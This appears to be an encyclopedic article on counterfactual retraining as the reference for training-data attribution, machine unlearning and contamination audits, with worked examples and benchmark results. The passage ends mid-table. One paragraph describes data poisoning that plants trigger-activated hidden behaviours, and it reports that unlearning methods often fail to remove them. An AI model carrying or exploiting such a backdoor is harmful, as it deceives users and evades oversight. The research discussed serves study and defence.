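# Counterfactual retraining as a reference standard in alignment research

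## What it means to compare a model with one never trained on the data

Counterfactual retraining measures how a piece of training data affected a machine-learning model. A researcher removes the data, repeats the same training procedure on what remains, and compares the new model with the original. The new model is the reference because it shows how the original would have turned out without the removed data. People use this reference when they delete personal data from models, trace a model's answers to particular documents, or investigate whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. Often nobody trains the reference model, and it only defines the result that a method requiring less computation should achieve.

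Here, a model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model fits a dataset. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A single number, the seed, determines these random choices.

### Notation and a worked example

The training procedure $A$ takes a dataset $D$ and a seed and produces a model, $A(D, \text{seed})$. The forget set $S$ is the part of $D$ whose effect someone wants to remove or measure, and the retain set $D \setminus S$ is the rest. The retrained reference is $A(D \setminus S, \text{seed})$, with the same architecture, algorithm and settings. Because another seed gives slightly different weights, most authors drop the seed from the notation and use $A(D \setminus S)$ for the distribution of models that the procedure could produce.

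To get a number out of the comparison, one picks a measured behaviour $m$, such as the probability of a right answer or the score on an exam, and subtracts:

$$\text{effect of } S = m(A(D)) - m(A(D \setminus S)).$$

Computing an average is a convenient toy case of training because it involves no randomness. For the data 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the trained "model" is their mean, 5. Without the 11, the same procedure gives 14/4 = 3.5, so the effect of that point is 1.5. Removing the 5 instead would change nothing, because it equals the mean.

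Suppose the data in this toy example held a second 11, so that the mean was 6. Removing one of the two copies lowers the mean to 5, an effect of 1. Removing both lowers it to 3.5, an effect of 2.5, which is more than the two single effects added together because when only one copy is removed, the other still raises the mean. The same thing happens in real training sets, which contain many near-duplicates and related examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, report that the influence of a coherent group of examples is generally larger than the sum of its members' influences. An effect therefore depends on both the forget set and the data that remains.

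### Leaving out one example

Statisticians were making this comparison decades before anyone worried about neural networks. Their concern was outliers. In ordinary least-squares regression a single extreme observation can drag the fitted line arbitrarily far, and the obvious check is to refit the line without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to work by Cook in 1977 and to Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it "case deletion diagnostics". The current name is the leave-one-out effect. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z$, with $L$ for the loss (a measure of error, so lower is better), it is

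$$L(z; A(D \setminus z_i)) - L(z; A(D)).$$

This subtraction reverses the order of the one above so that a positive value means the example helped. Computing it for all $n$ examples requires training $n + 1$ models, or more if runs are repeated to average out the effect of the random seed.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the comparison onto the training example itself. If $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label, the memorization score is

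$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(D)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(D \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is a trained model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. In words, it is how much likelier the model is to give an example's label because that example was in the data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate it with a photograph of a cat that carries the wrong label "chair". A model can fit that label if the photograph is in its training set, and would almost never produce it otherwise, so the score is close to 1. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat scores near 0, even though the model gets it right every time, because the other cats would have been enough. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed level, 0.5 for instance.

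High scores are common. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, score 0.3 or more. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for a random set of the same size, so a lot of what the models memorized was useful. To get the estimates, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every image compared the models that had it with the models that lacked it. This takes far less computation than training a model without each image in turn, but it slightly changes the estimand, the exact quantity that a method tries to estimate, which becomes the effect of adding an image to a random 70% of the dataset.

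### Estimating the effect by a derivative

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from the leave-one-out question, how predictions would change without a given training point, and answer it with calculus. Training, on their account, finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the data. Give one example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and the minimum shifts. The rate at which it shifts is

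$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the data as a whole limit a change in the parameters. Together they give the rate at which the trained parameters change with $\epsilon$, the weight added to the example. Every example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and multiplying the rate by $-1/n$ estimates the parameter change. The dot product of that change with the gradient of a test example's loss estimates how much the test loss would change.

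The shortcut is inexact for the five numbers. The mean minimises squared error, and its rate of change for the point 11 is 11 − 5 = 6. Multiplying by −1/5 gives a change of −1.2, so the estimated mean without the 11 is 3.8, while the true mean is 3.5.

| Point removed | Mean of the rest | Leave-one-out effect | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.75 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
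| 4 | 5.25 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Every estimate is a fifth too small because the derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, and removing one of five points is a much larger change. For a mean, the shortfall is always $1/n$ of the effect, so with 50,000 points it would be negligible.

The derivation of the estimate assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point and training that reaches that point, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for neural networks. Koh and Liang tested a simple classifier of handwritten digits that meets these assumptions, and found that the estimated and actual effects of removing each of the 500 most influential training points matched closely. They also tested a small neural network, but after removing each point they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps, which is a less demanding test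 than retraining from scratch.

### Predicting many retrained models at once

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Attribution methods, such as influence functions, score each training example by its importance to a given output. Judging these scores by eye is unreliable, because a training image can look very like a test image but have little effect on how the model classifies it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed testing the scores by how well they predict what would happen if you trained on a given part of the data.

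Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, works as follows. Draw random subsets $D_1, \dots, D_M$ of the training data, all of the same size. Train a model on each and record its output $m_z$ on a test example $z$. Then predict each output by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in that subset, and compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\Big(\{m_z(A(D_j))\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in D_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

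A score of 1 means the method ranks the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the right order. The final score is the average over many test examples. Park and colleagues judged that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for an estimate. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the score as the field's standard metric and defines the outcome for each subset as an average over seeds.

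Ilyas and colleagues gave good reason to think such predictions possible in *Datamodels* (2022). They fitted additive scores directly to the outputs of retrained image classifiers. They then checked the predictions on fresh subsets, training 100 models on each subset to average out chance, and found a nearly perfect match. But fitting the scores takes a very large number of retrained models. Other methods try to reach similar scores from a handful of models, but Park and colleagues found that influence-function estimates for neural networks did poorly on this test.

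The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation cannot show whether predicted changes have the right size. In the toy example, take the influence estimates in the table as scores and consider subsets of three numbers. The scores for 2, 3 and 4 add up to −1.2, and the actual mean is 3. For 4, 5 and 11 they add up to 1.0, and the mean is about 6.67. The predicted gap is 2.2 and the real one is 3.67, yet the scores put all possible subsets in the right order, so the linear datamodeling score is a perfect 1. The linear datamodeling score is also restricted to predictions that are sums of individual scores. In one experiment in the same paper, a predictor that allowed for interactions between groups of data had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outcomes, but only 0.386 when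 it was reduced to a sum of individual scores.

Random subsets also differ from leave-one-out because they typically omit a large share of the data, often half. A method that accurately ranks the models trained on these subsets can predict the effect of large, random removals. This is indirect evidence about how well it predicts the effect of removing one chosen document.

### Reaching the reference: unlearning

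Machine unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to produce the reference, whereas attribution only has to predict it. The demand for unlearning came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) remarks that this rule is workable for records in a database, but that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. Cao and Yang introduced the term "unlearning" in 2015. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. Thousands of classifiers already depended on the collection, which raised the question of what should happen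 to them.

Ginart and colleagues answered that each model should look as if it had learned from the remaining patients only. For a procedure with random choices there is no single model to match, so they required equality in distribution. If $U$ is the unlearning algorithm, unlearning is exact when

$$U(A(D), S, D) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus S),$$

meaning that every possible model is as likely to come out of one side as out of the other. Retraining from scratch satisfies this trivially, and the research problem is to do it for less. With the toy model it is easy: store the total, 25, and the count, 5, and to forget the 11 subtract it and divide 14 by 4. Neural networks keep no such running total. For them, according to Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the only known exact approach is to retrain all or part of the model.

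Approximate unlearning settles for a distribution close to the reference. The usual yardstick comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can alter the output of a computation. An algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$
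$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small additive allowance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, if retraining produces a kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning must produce it roughly 8% to 12% of the time. Setting both parameters to zero gives exact unlearning.

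Triantafillou and colleagues (2024) interpret the definition as a guessing game, which makes it measurable. An attacker receives a model and must say whether it was retrained or unlearned. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no attacker can keep both kinds of error low, whatever their computing power. An attacker who is wrong only 10% of the time in each direction shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 9$, about 2.2 (taking $\delta$ as zero), while an attacker who does no better than chance shows nothing about $\varepsilon$. The organisers of a 2023 competition scored entries this way. Entrants started with a model that guesses ages from photographs and had to make it forget certain people. For each forgotten photograph, the organisers compared the confidence of many unlearned models with that of many retrained ones, tried a range of simple attacks, and kept the most successful. The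 resulting $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound, since a stronger attack might separate the two groups better.

Definitions differ on what has to match between the two models. The competition paper defines the match by the models' weights, whereas Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, define it by the models' output on each input. The second definition is weaker, because different weights can give the same outputs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow either definition and any reasonable measure of distance, provided the baseline is always a model retrained without the forget set.

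None of these definitions requires the model to fail on the forgotten material. If the retrained reference would still label a deleted cat photograph correctly because it learned from the other cats, the unlearned model should too. When the examples in a forget set have low memorization scores and little influence on anything else, the original model is already close to the reference, and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues conclude that it should be left alone. Deletion also does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that an operation that publishes the entire remaining dataset could still count as perfect deletion of the removed record.

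### Asking what a score would have been

Contamination audits apply the same comparison to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring and ranking models, and contamination is the presence of those questions, their answers or close variants in the training data. Here $S$ is the leaked material and $m$ is the benchmark score. If a model scores 80% and its retrained reference would have scored 74%, the leak raised the model's score by six points.

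Much of the evidence that auditors can gather bears only on whether $S$ is empty. A search of the training corpus may turn up the questions. Membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given example was in its training data, can suggest that the questions were there without access to the corpus. Neither method gives the six points, because the reference model might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. As with the doubled 11, if an auditor removes the exact copies of a question but leaves a paraphrase, the measured effect will be too small.

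### Three points of dispute

The reference $A(D \setminus S)$ is well defined only after somebody decides what belongs in $S$ and what "the same procedure" means for a smaller dataset. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets the goal as closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure", so the goal depends heavily on what counts as suitable. Training randomness is a further difficulty. For one small image classifier, Vary and colleagues estimated that the seed contributed 3.43 times as much variance to the outputs as the choice of training subset did.

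Retraining can take too much compute to be practical. Feldman and Zhang calculated that directly estimating every memorization score for a dataset of 50,000 examples, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. For the largest language models, even one extra run may be infeasible, in which case researchers cannot compute the standard they use to judge methods that need less compute.

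A model retrained without the data is a good reference for legal deletion requests, which aim to remove the influence of particular records, but it may be less suitable for safety. Someone who wants a model to be unable to help build a weapon cares about what the model can do, regardless of which documents it learned from. A model retrained without one set of dangerous texts may have learned the same things from others, so some researchers, including Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, now want separate terms for the two aims.

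## The view that unlearning succeeds only if it matches retraining

Yoon and colleagues also want separate terms. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained reference, exactly or approximately, for a precisely specified forget set. Other methods that researchers now call unlearning would need other names: refusal for training a model to turn down certain questions, suppression for lowering the probability of certain answers, and editing for replacing one fact with another. A filter on a chatbot's output doesn't change the model's weights.

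Proponents of this view argue that retraining settles what a model should forget. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France is no clearer, because a model might still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Someone has to decide what such requests cover, and reasonable people could decide differently. If the request is instead to delete 400 listed documents, nobody has to make that decision, because a model retrained without them shows which facts should disappear and which should stay, even if the person making the request wanted some of the remaining facts gone.

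### Why a lower score can be worse

Many tests of unlearning score a language model's answers to questions about the forgotten material and count a lower score as better. A common score is ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used it on questions about a set of news articles. The original model scored 63.9 out of 100 and the retrained model 33.1. A model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, scored 0. With the Harry Potter books as the forget set, the three scores were 59.4, 28.9 and 0. The retain set for the books was a fan encyclopedia about the series, so the retrained model had another source for many of the facts.

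Gradient ascent got a perfect forget-set score, but it destroyed the model's ability to answer at all. The resulting model scored 0 on questions about the retained material, while the retrained models scored 55.0 and 74.5.

Part of a retrained model's score doesn't reflect knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about fictional authors, and the language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 before it was trained on any of the answers. A model can repeat the author's name and guess the rest, and its answer will still share many words with the correct one.

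In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked retrained and unlearned models for the profession of an invented author's father. Three models retrained with different seeds had not seen the answer in training but made similar guesses. They gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The unlearned model closest to the retrained ones, out of five, gave that answer a probability of about one in a billion. The unlearned models tended to repeat a single word, produce gibberish or reply that the subject was outside their understanding.

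Refusal can also reveal the deletion. Cho and colleagues saw this with image generators that had unlearned Van Gogh's style. When a prompt named Van Gogh, these produced pictures in no particular style, whereas retrained models drew in a consistent but wrong style. Anyone comparing prompts could work out what had been removed, which defeats part of the purpose of a privacy request.

The guesses are a weakness of the retrained reference too. If the author were real, a made-up profession might harm that person more than a refusal would. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can invent facts, and reply that unlearning is meant to remove the influence of data, not to guarantee accuracy. A company that wants refusals should say so and evaluate them as a policy. The reply is consistent, but it means a correctly unlearned model may still need a refusal rule, which would make it differ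 from the reference again.

### Skills learned from the deleted data

Models also learn skills from examples. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill that comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. In their main example, a company trains a model without permission on mathematical reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics, and the owner of the traces then demands that the company unlearn them.

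The company could make the model refuse every question in that dataset, and a test based on those questions would show complete success. But the model would still be better at mathematics. Say the original model solves 70% of a fresh set of problems, and a model retrained without the traces solves 50%. If the unlearned model solves 69%, it has kept nearly all the benefit of the unauthorized data. The 69% counts as a failure only because the retrained model scores lower. If the retrained model had also scored 69%, the company could legitimately keep the skill, since the model would have had it without the traces.

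This is the best argument for the retrained reference, because blocking answers plainly doesn't give the owner of the traces what they asked for. Yoon and colleagues openly accept a drawback, which is that their definition of unlearning excludes methods designed to preserve a useful skill that came from the forget set, even though such methods may be valuable.

The mathematical example is a thought experiment, but data poisoning provides some empirical evidence. An attacker poisons a dataset by adding examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as misclassifying any input that contains a certain trigger. A model retrained without those examples should lack the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour across several kinds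 of attack and model.

### What four benchmarks measure

Of the four benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues examine, only TOFU and MUSE contain a retrained reference. The other two are RWKU (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and WMDP (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024).

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main measure of forgetting | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Similarity of truth ratios to the reference's | Yes, and the forgetting score depends on it |
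| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Overlap in wording; membership inference | Yes, but only the privacy score is calculated from it |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Overlap in wording, including under adversarial prompts | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on four-choice questions | No |

TOFU contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune (further train) an existing model on all 200, then try to make it unlearn some of them. The reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

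The test begins with the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question. One question is about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro mostly writes, and the answer is historical fiction. Because the model has practised one exact wording of that answer, Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase, $\tilde a$. They also use five wrong answers in the same form, one of which says "romance". For a question $q$,

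$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\hat a_i$ is a wrong answer and $|\cdot|$ is an answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the right answer gets 0.8 per token and the wrong ones average 0.4, $R$ is 0.5, a sign that the model knows the answer. A model with no idea should give a ratio nearer 1.

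The second step is a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Researchers calculate $R$ for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, which gives two lists. For any value of $R$, they compare the share of each list at or below it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality, and a high one counts as good forgetting. When Maini and colleagues compared the reference with a model that had not unlearned the 20 authors, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. On the smallest forget set, none of the four unlearning methods they tested reached 0.05, the usual threshold. On larger forget sets, the models that scored well had become unusable.

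A high p-value is weak evidence of a match, because it means only that the test found no difference. With 40 questions from two authors, the shares must differ by about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 400 questions from 20 authors, a difference of about 0.10 is enough. The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio came from, so two models that answer different questions correctly could pass.

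Cho and colleagues also found that the score can improve while the model still recites answers from the forget set word for word. After gradient ascent on the smallest forget set, the base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, an apparently large improvement, but only the paraphrases had become less probable, not the original wording. A p-value near $10^{-5}$ is still a clear failure by TOFU's threshold, so the example is stronger evidence against trusting improvements in the score than against trusting a pass.

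Their alternative is to sample 100 answers to each question from both models and measure how much more probable each model's answers are under that model than under the other. On TOFU, all five methods they tested produced models much further from the retrained model than retrained models with different seeds were from each other. In the image experiments, the original model was 84.4 from the reference on prompts for Monet's style, the unlearned models were between 171.6 and 334.7 away, and two retrained models were 0.27 apart. By this measure, leaving the model alone would have been better than using any of the unlearning methods. These distances need some caution because the measure has no upper limit and becomes enormous when one model assigns almost no probability to the other's answers. The retrained image models were also trained without all three styles under study, while each unlearned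 model had to lose only one.

**MUSE.** Lee and colleagues begin from the principle that an unlearned model should match a retrained one on any measure. Their scores for wording and knowledge don't follow it, since lower simply counts as better. Their privacy score does. It uses a membership inference attack that tries to tell forgotten texts from similar texts that the model never saw. The attack's success is an area under a curve, AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, and

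$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}.$$

The score is a percentage, and anything within 5 points of zero passes. A large negative score means that the model still responds to the texts as familiar, and a large positive one means that it responds to them as unusually unfamiliar. On the news articles, six of the eight methods scored above 95 or below −95. Gradient ascent almost passed, with a score of 5.2, but its model could no longer answer anything. A model can therefore match the reference on a single statistic for the wrong reason. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the attack behind this statistic can give quite different results on different samples of text.

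Later researchers have kept MUSE's mixture of standards. *GROM* (2026) reports a privacy score of −3.80 on the news articles, close to the retrained model's score of zero, but still treats less verbatim reproduction as better. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers that use TOFU drop its retrained reference and check only whether the model fails to reproduce the answers.

The RWKU and WMDP benchmarks could not have a retrained reference as they stand, because neither specifies a forget set. RWKU supplies a famous person's name and a model, but no documents. Jin and colleagues defend this as realistic, because a model may have learned one fact from many passages and nobody can find them all. Of RWKU's 13,131 test questions, 6,984 are adversarial, such as role-play prompts, which makes it a demanding test of suppression.

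*ICCU* (2026) counts 3,668 questions in WMDP and notes that the hazardous knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining data. The purpose is to reduce malicious use, so a low score is desirable whatever a retrained model would get. Yoon and colleagues accept that purpose, but they object that a paper can claim to have removed the influence of data and then offer a low score on such questions as proof.

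### Agreement inside the network

Matching a retrained model's answers may not be enough if the network still holds the forgotten information in a recoverable form. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested this with image classifiers. Their main experiment used ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The forget set was all 5,000 training images of aeroplanes. They applied seven unlearning methods, trained ten reference models without the aeroplanes, and kept one more retrained model as a control.

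Their measure of agreement is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Take the activations in the network's last layer before the output, with one row per image, and call them $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are then tables of how similar each model finds every pair of images, and

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

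compares the two tables entry by entry. A value of 1 means that the tables have the same pattern, even if individual neurons in the two networks play different roles. Yong and colleagues also froze each network, trained a new output layer on all ten classes, and checked how well it recognised aeroplanes.

| Model | Accuracy on aeroplanes | CKA with retrained models, on aeroplanes | Accuracy on aeroplanes with a new output layer |
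|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% |

The two remaining methods, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, reduced accuracy on the other classes. Agreement between pairs of retrained models was mostly between 0.777 and 0.836. All seven methods fell outside that range, so differences between seeds don't explain the low values. SCRUB was further from the retrained models than the original model was.

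It is less clear how much this gap matters in practice. Yong and colleagues measured how easily models relearn by training them again on five aeroplane images until they recognised 90% of unseen aeroplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. SSD needed 25 to 35 passes, and POUR-D needed 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded, which suggests that some of the old knowledge had survived. But Amnesiac, with a CKA of only 0.087, never reached 90%. Distance from the reference therefore doesn't predict how easily a model relearns. SCRUB makes the diagnosis harder still, because it resembles a retrained model when judged by the new output layer but not when judged by CKA.

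Requiring agreement inside the network is stricter than the standard of Yoon and colleagues, who accept a match in behaviour. Yong and colleagues tested only the removal of whole classes from image classifiers. They found a similar pattern with larger datasets and other networks, though with a single reference model each. A classifier retrained without aeroplanes scores zero on them, so these experiments do not reproduce the problem with language models, where the right score on forgotten material is somewhere above zero.

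### When nobody can retrain

Training the ten reference models took just under one GPU-hour in total, but retraining a leading language model without part of its pretraining data is often infeasible. The objection is that a definition of success should not depend on a model that nobody will ever build. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be well defined without being practical. They say researchers who can't retrain a large model should choose the best available proxy and state what it does and doesn't approximate. They suggest repeating only the stage of training that used the forget set, retraining smaller models, or using a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the forget set was introduced.

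The first kind of proxy works well in TOFU and MUSE. Both introduce the forget set by fine-tuning a base model that had not seen it, so repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set gives almost exactly the right reference and takes modest compute. An earlier checkpoint is riskier because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards, not just the forget set, so an unlearned model that matched it would have forgotten too much.

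Retraining is harder to match when a model has been trained in several stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen language models on the same four datasets, varying the forget set's position in the sequence. They then applied the same unlearning methods to each model, using only the forget set. In some models, the effect on school mathematics accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points with the training order, and forgetting was nearly always slowest when the forget set had come last. They also proved that two versions of a simple linear model trained in opposite orders diverge exponentially under gradient ascent, so the method can't make both match the same retrained model.

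Yu and colleagues conclude that matching retraining is an ill-posed goal for methods of this kind. But if the reference keeps each model's own order of stages, there are two targets instead of one. The result then counts more against methods that ignore the order than against the goal. The dependence on order still makes proxies harder to build, because an outsider who doesn't know the order can't repeat it.

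For pretraining data in a very large model, usually nobody can check how close the proxy is to the true reference. In the mathematics example, suppose the proxy solves 50% of the fresh problems and the true reference could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An unlearned model that solves 52% might then be a perfect match or 12 points too good, while one that solves 69% fails wherever in that range the reference lies. A rough proxy can thus expose a bad failure, provided somebody can put a limit on its error. That limit would have to come from smaller models, on the assumption that the error doesn't grow with size, and testing that assumption would take the retraining run that nobody can afford.

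The reply therefore successfully defends the definition, but it gives much less support to any particular claim that a large model has unlearned part of its pretraining data, because agreement with an unchecked proxy shows only that the model resembles the proxy. Yoon and colleagues' own rule, that the term should match the guarantee, would then require another term, such as suppression, for most such claims.

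## The view that influence functions should be judged by a local change, not by retraining

Influence functions often predict retrained neural networks badly. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that the estimates are good and retraining is the wrong comparison, whereas the usual conclusion is that the estimates are poor. On their account, an influence function describes how a finished model would shift if one example lost a little weight. Because of how the estimate is derived, in a neural network it can differ greatly from the effect of retraining without the example.

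### From a small reweighting to an estimate

The derivation in Koh and Liang begins by giving one training example $z_k$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the average loss over all $n$ examples, the trained parameters become

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_k, \theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_k, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

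This is true for every small $\epsilon$, which means that the left side doesn't change as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating it and setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_k, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_k, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$.

For the mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, this formula predicted that removing the 11 would lower the mean by 1.2, when the true fall is 1.5. The exact minimum shows where the difference comes from:

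$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{5 + 11\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}.$$

The slope of this curve is 6 at the start and about 9.4 once the 11 has lost all its weight, but the estimate uses 6 throughout. The estimate is almost exact for a smaller change. Removing a tenth of the 11's weight lowers the mean by 0.122, and the estimate is 0.12.

Deep networks break the assumptions behind this calculation. The derivation assumes a single minimum, but a network usually has more parameters than training examples, and many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. The set that training reaches depends on the starting weights. The derivation also assumes that the gradient is zero when training ends, but people often stop early to save compute or avoid overfitting. Finally, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. In a network it can be flat in some directions, in which case $H$ has no inverse,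 or curve downwards, in which case the formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $H$. Even a damped Hessian is far too large to invert directly, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang used iterative approximations instead, including LiSSA, which uses only a sample of the data in each step. Later researchers avoided the assumption of a single minimum. Some derived influence functions from the distribution of models that training could produce, while others differentiated through one fixed training run, in a method called MAGIC.

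### Early agreement and later doubts

Koh and Liang knew that networks broke the assumptions, and the small network they tested had most of these problems. It had 2,616 parameters, had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and needed damping. For the 100 most influential training examples, the predicted and actual changes in test loss still had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by training the finished network further, so the comparison was already with a fairly local change. They described influence functions as measuring local changes, and left open how to study larger ones, such as the effect of all the patients from one hospital.

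Basu, Pope and Feizi reached a much less favourable result in 2020. They compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining in deep networks and called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous", according to Bae and colleagues. Accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian, and even the choice of test example.

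Because of such results, many researchers judged influence functions indirectly, for instance by counting how many deliberately mislabelled examples the functions found. Bae and colleagues object that such tests do little to help anyone improve the estimates. Someone who writes a new solver for the inverse Hessian can't tell from the count whether its output is more accurate, because nobody has specified the right answer.

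### Where the gap comes from

To find one, Bae and colleagues moved from retraining to the influence function in steps, changing one thing at a time. They trained a network, picked 20 training examples at random, and for each example produced six versions of the network without it:

1. They retrained from the original starting weights.
2. They continued training from the finished weights instead.
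3. They added a penalty for moving away from the finished weights, which is what damping amounts to.
4. They replaced the training objective with one that the finished network already satisfies, by penalising any departure from its current predictions.
5. They replaced the network's outputs with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
6. They solved the resulting equations approximately with LiSSA, which gives the influence estimate.

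The size of each step is the distance between one version's outputs on the training data and the next version's. Bae and colleagues call the five steps the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearization error and the solver error.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
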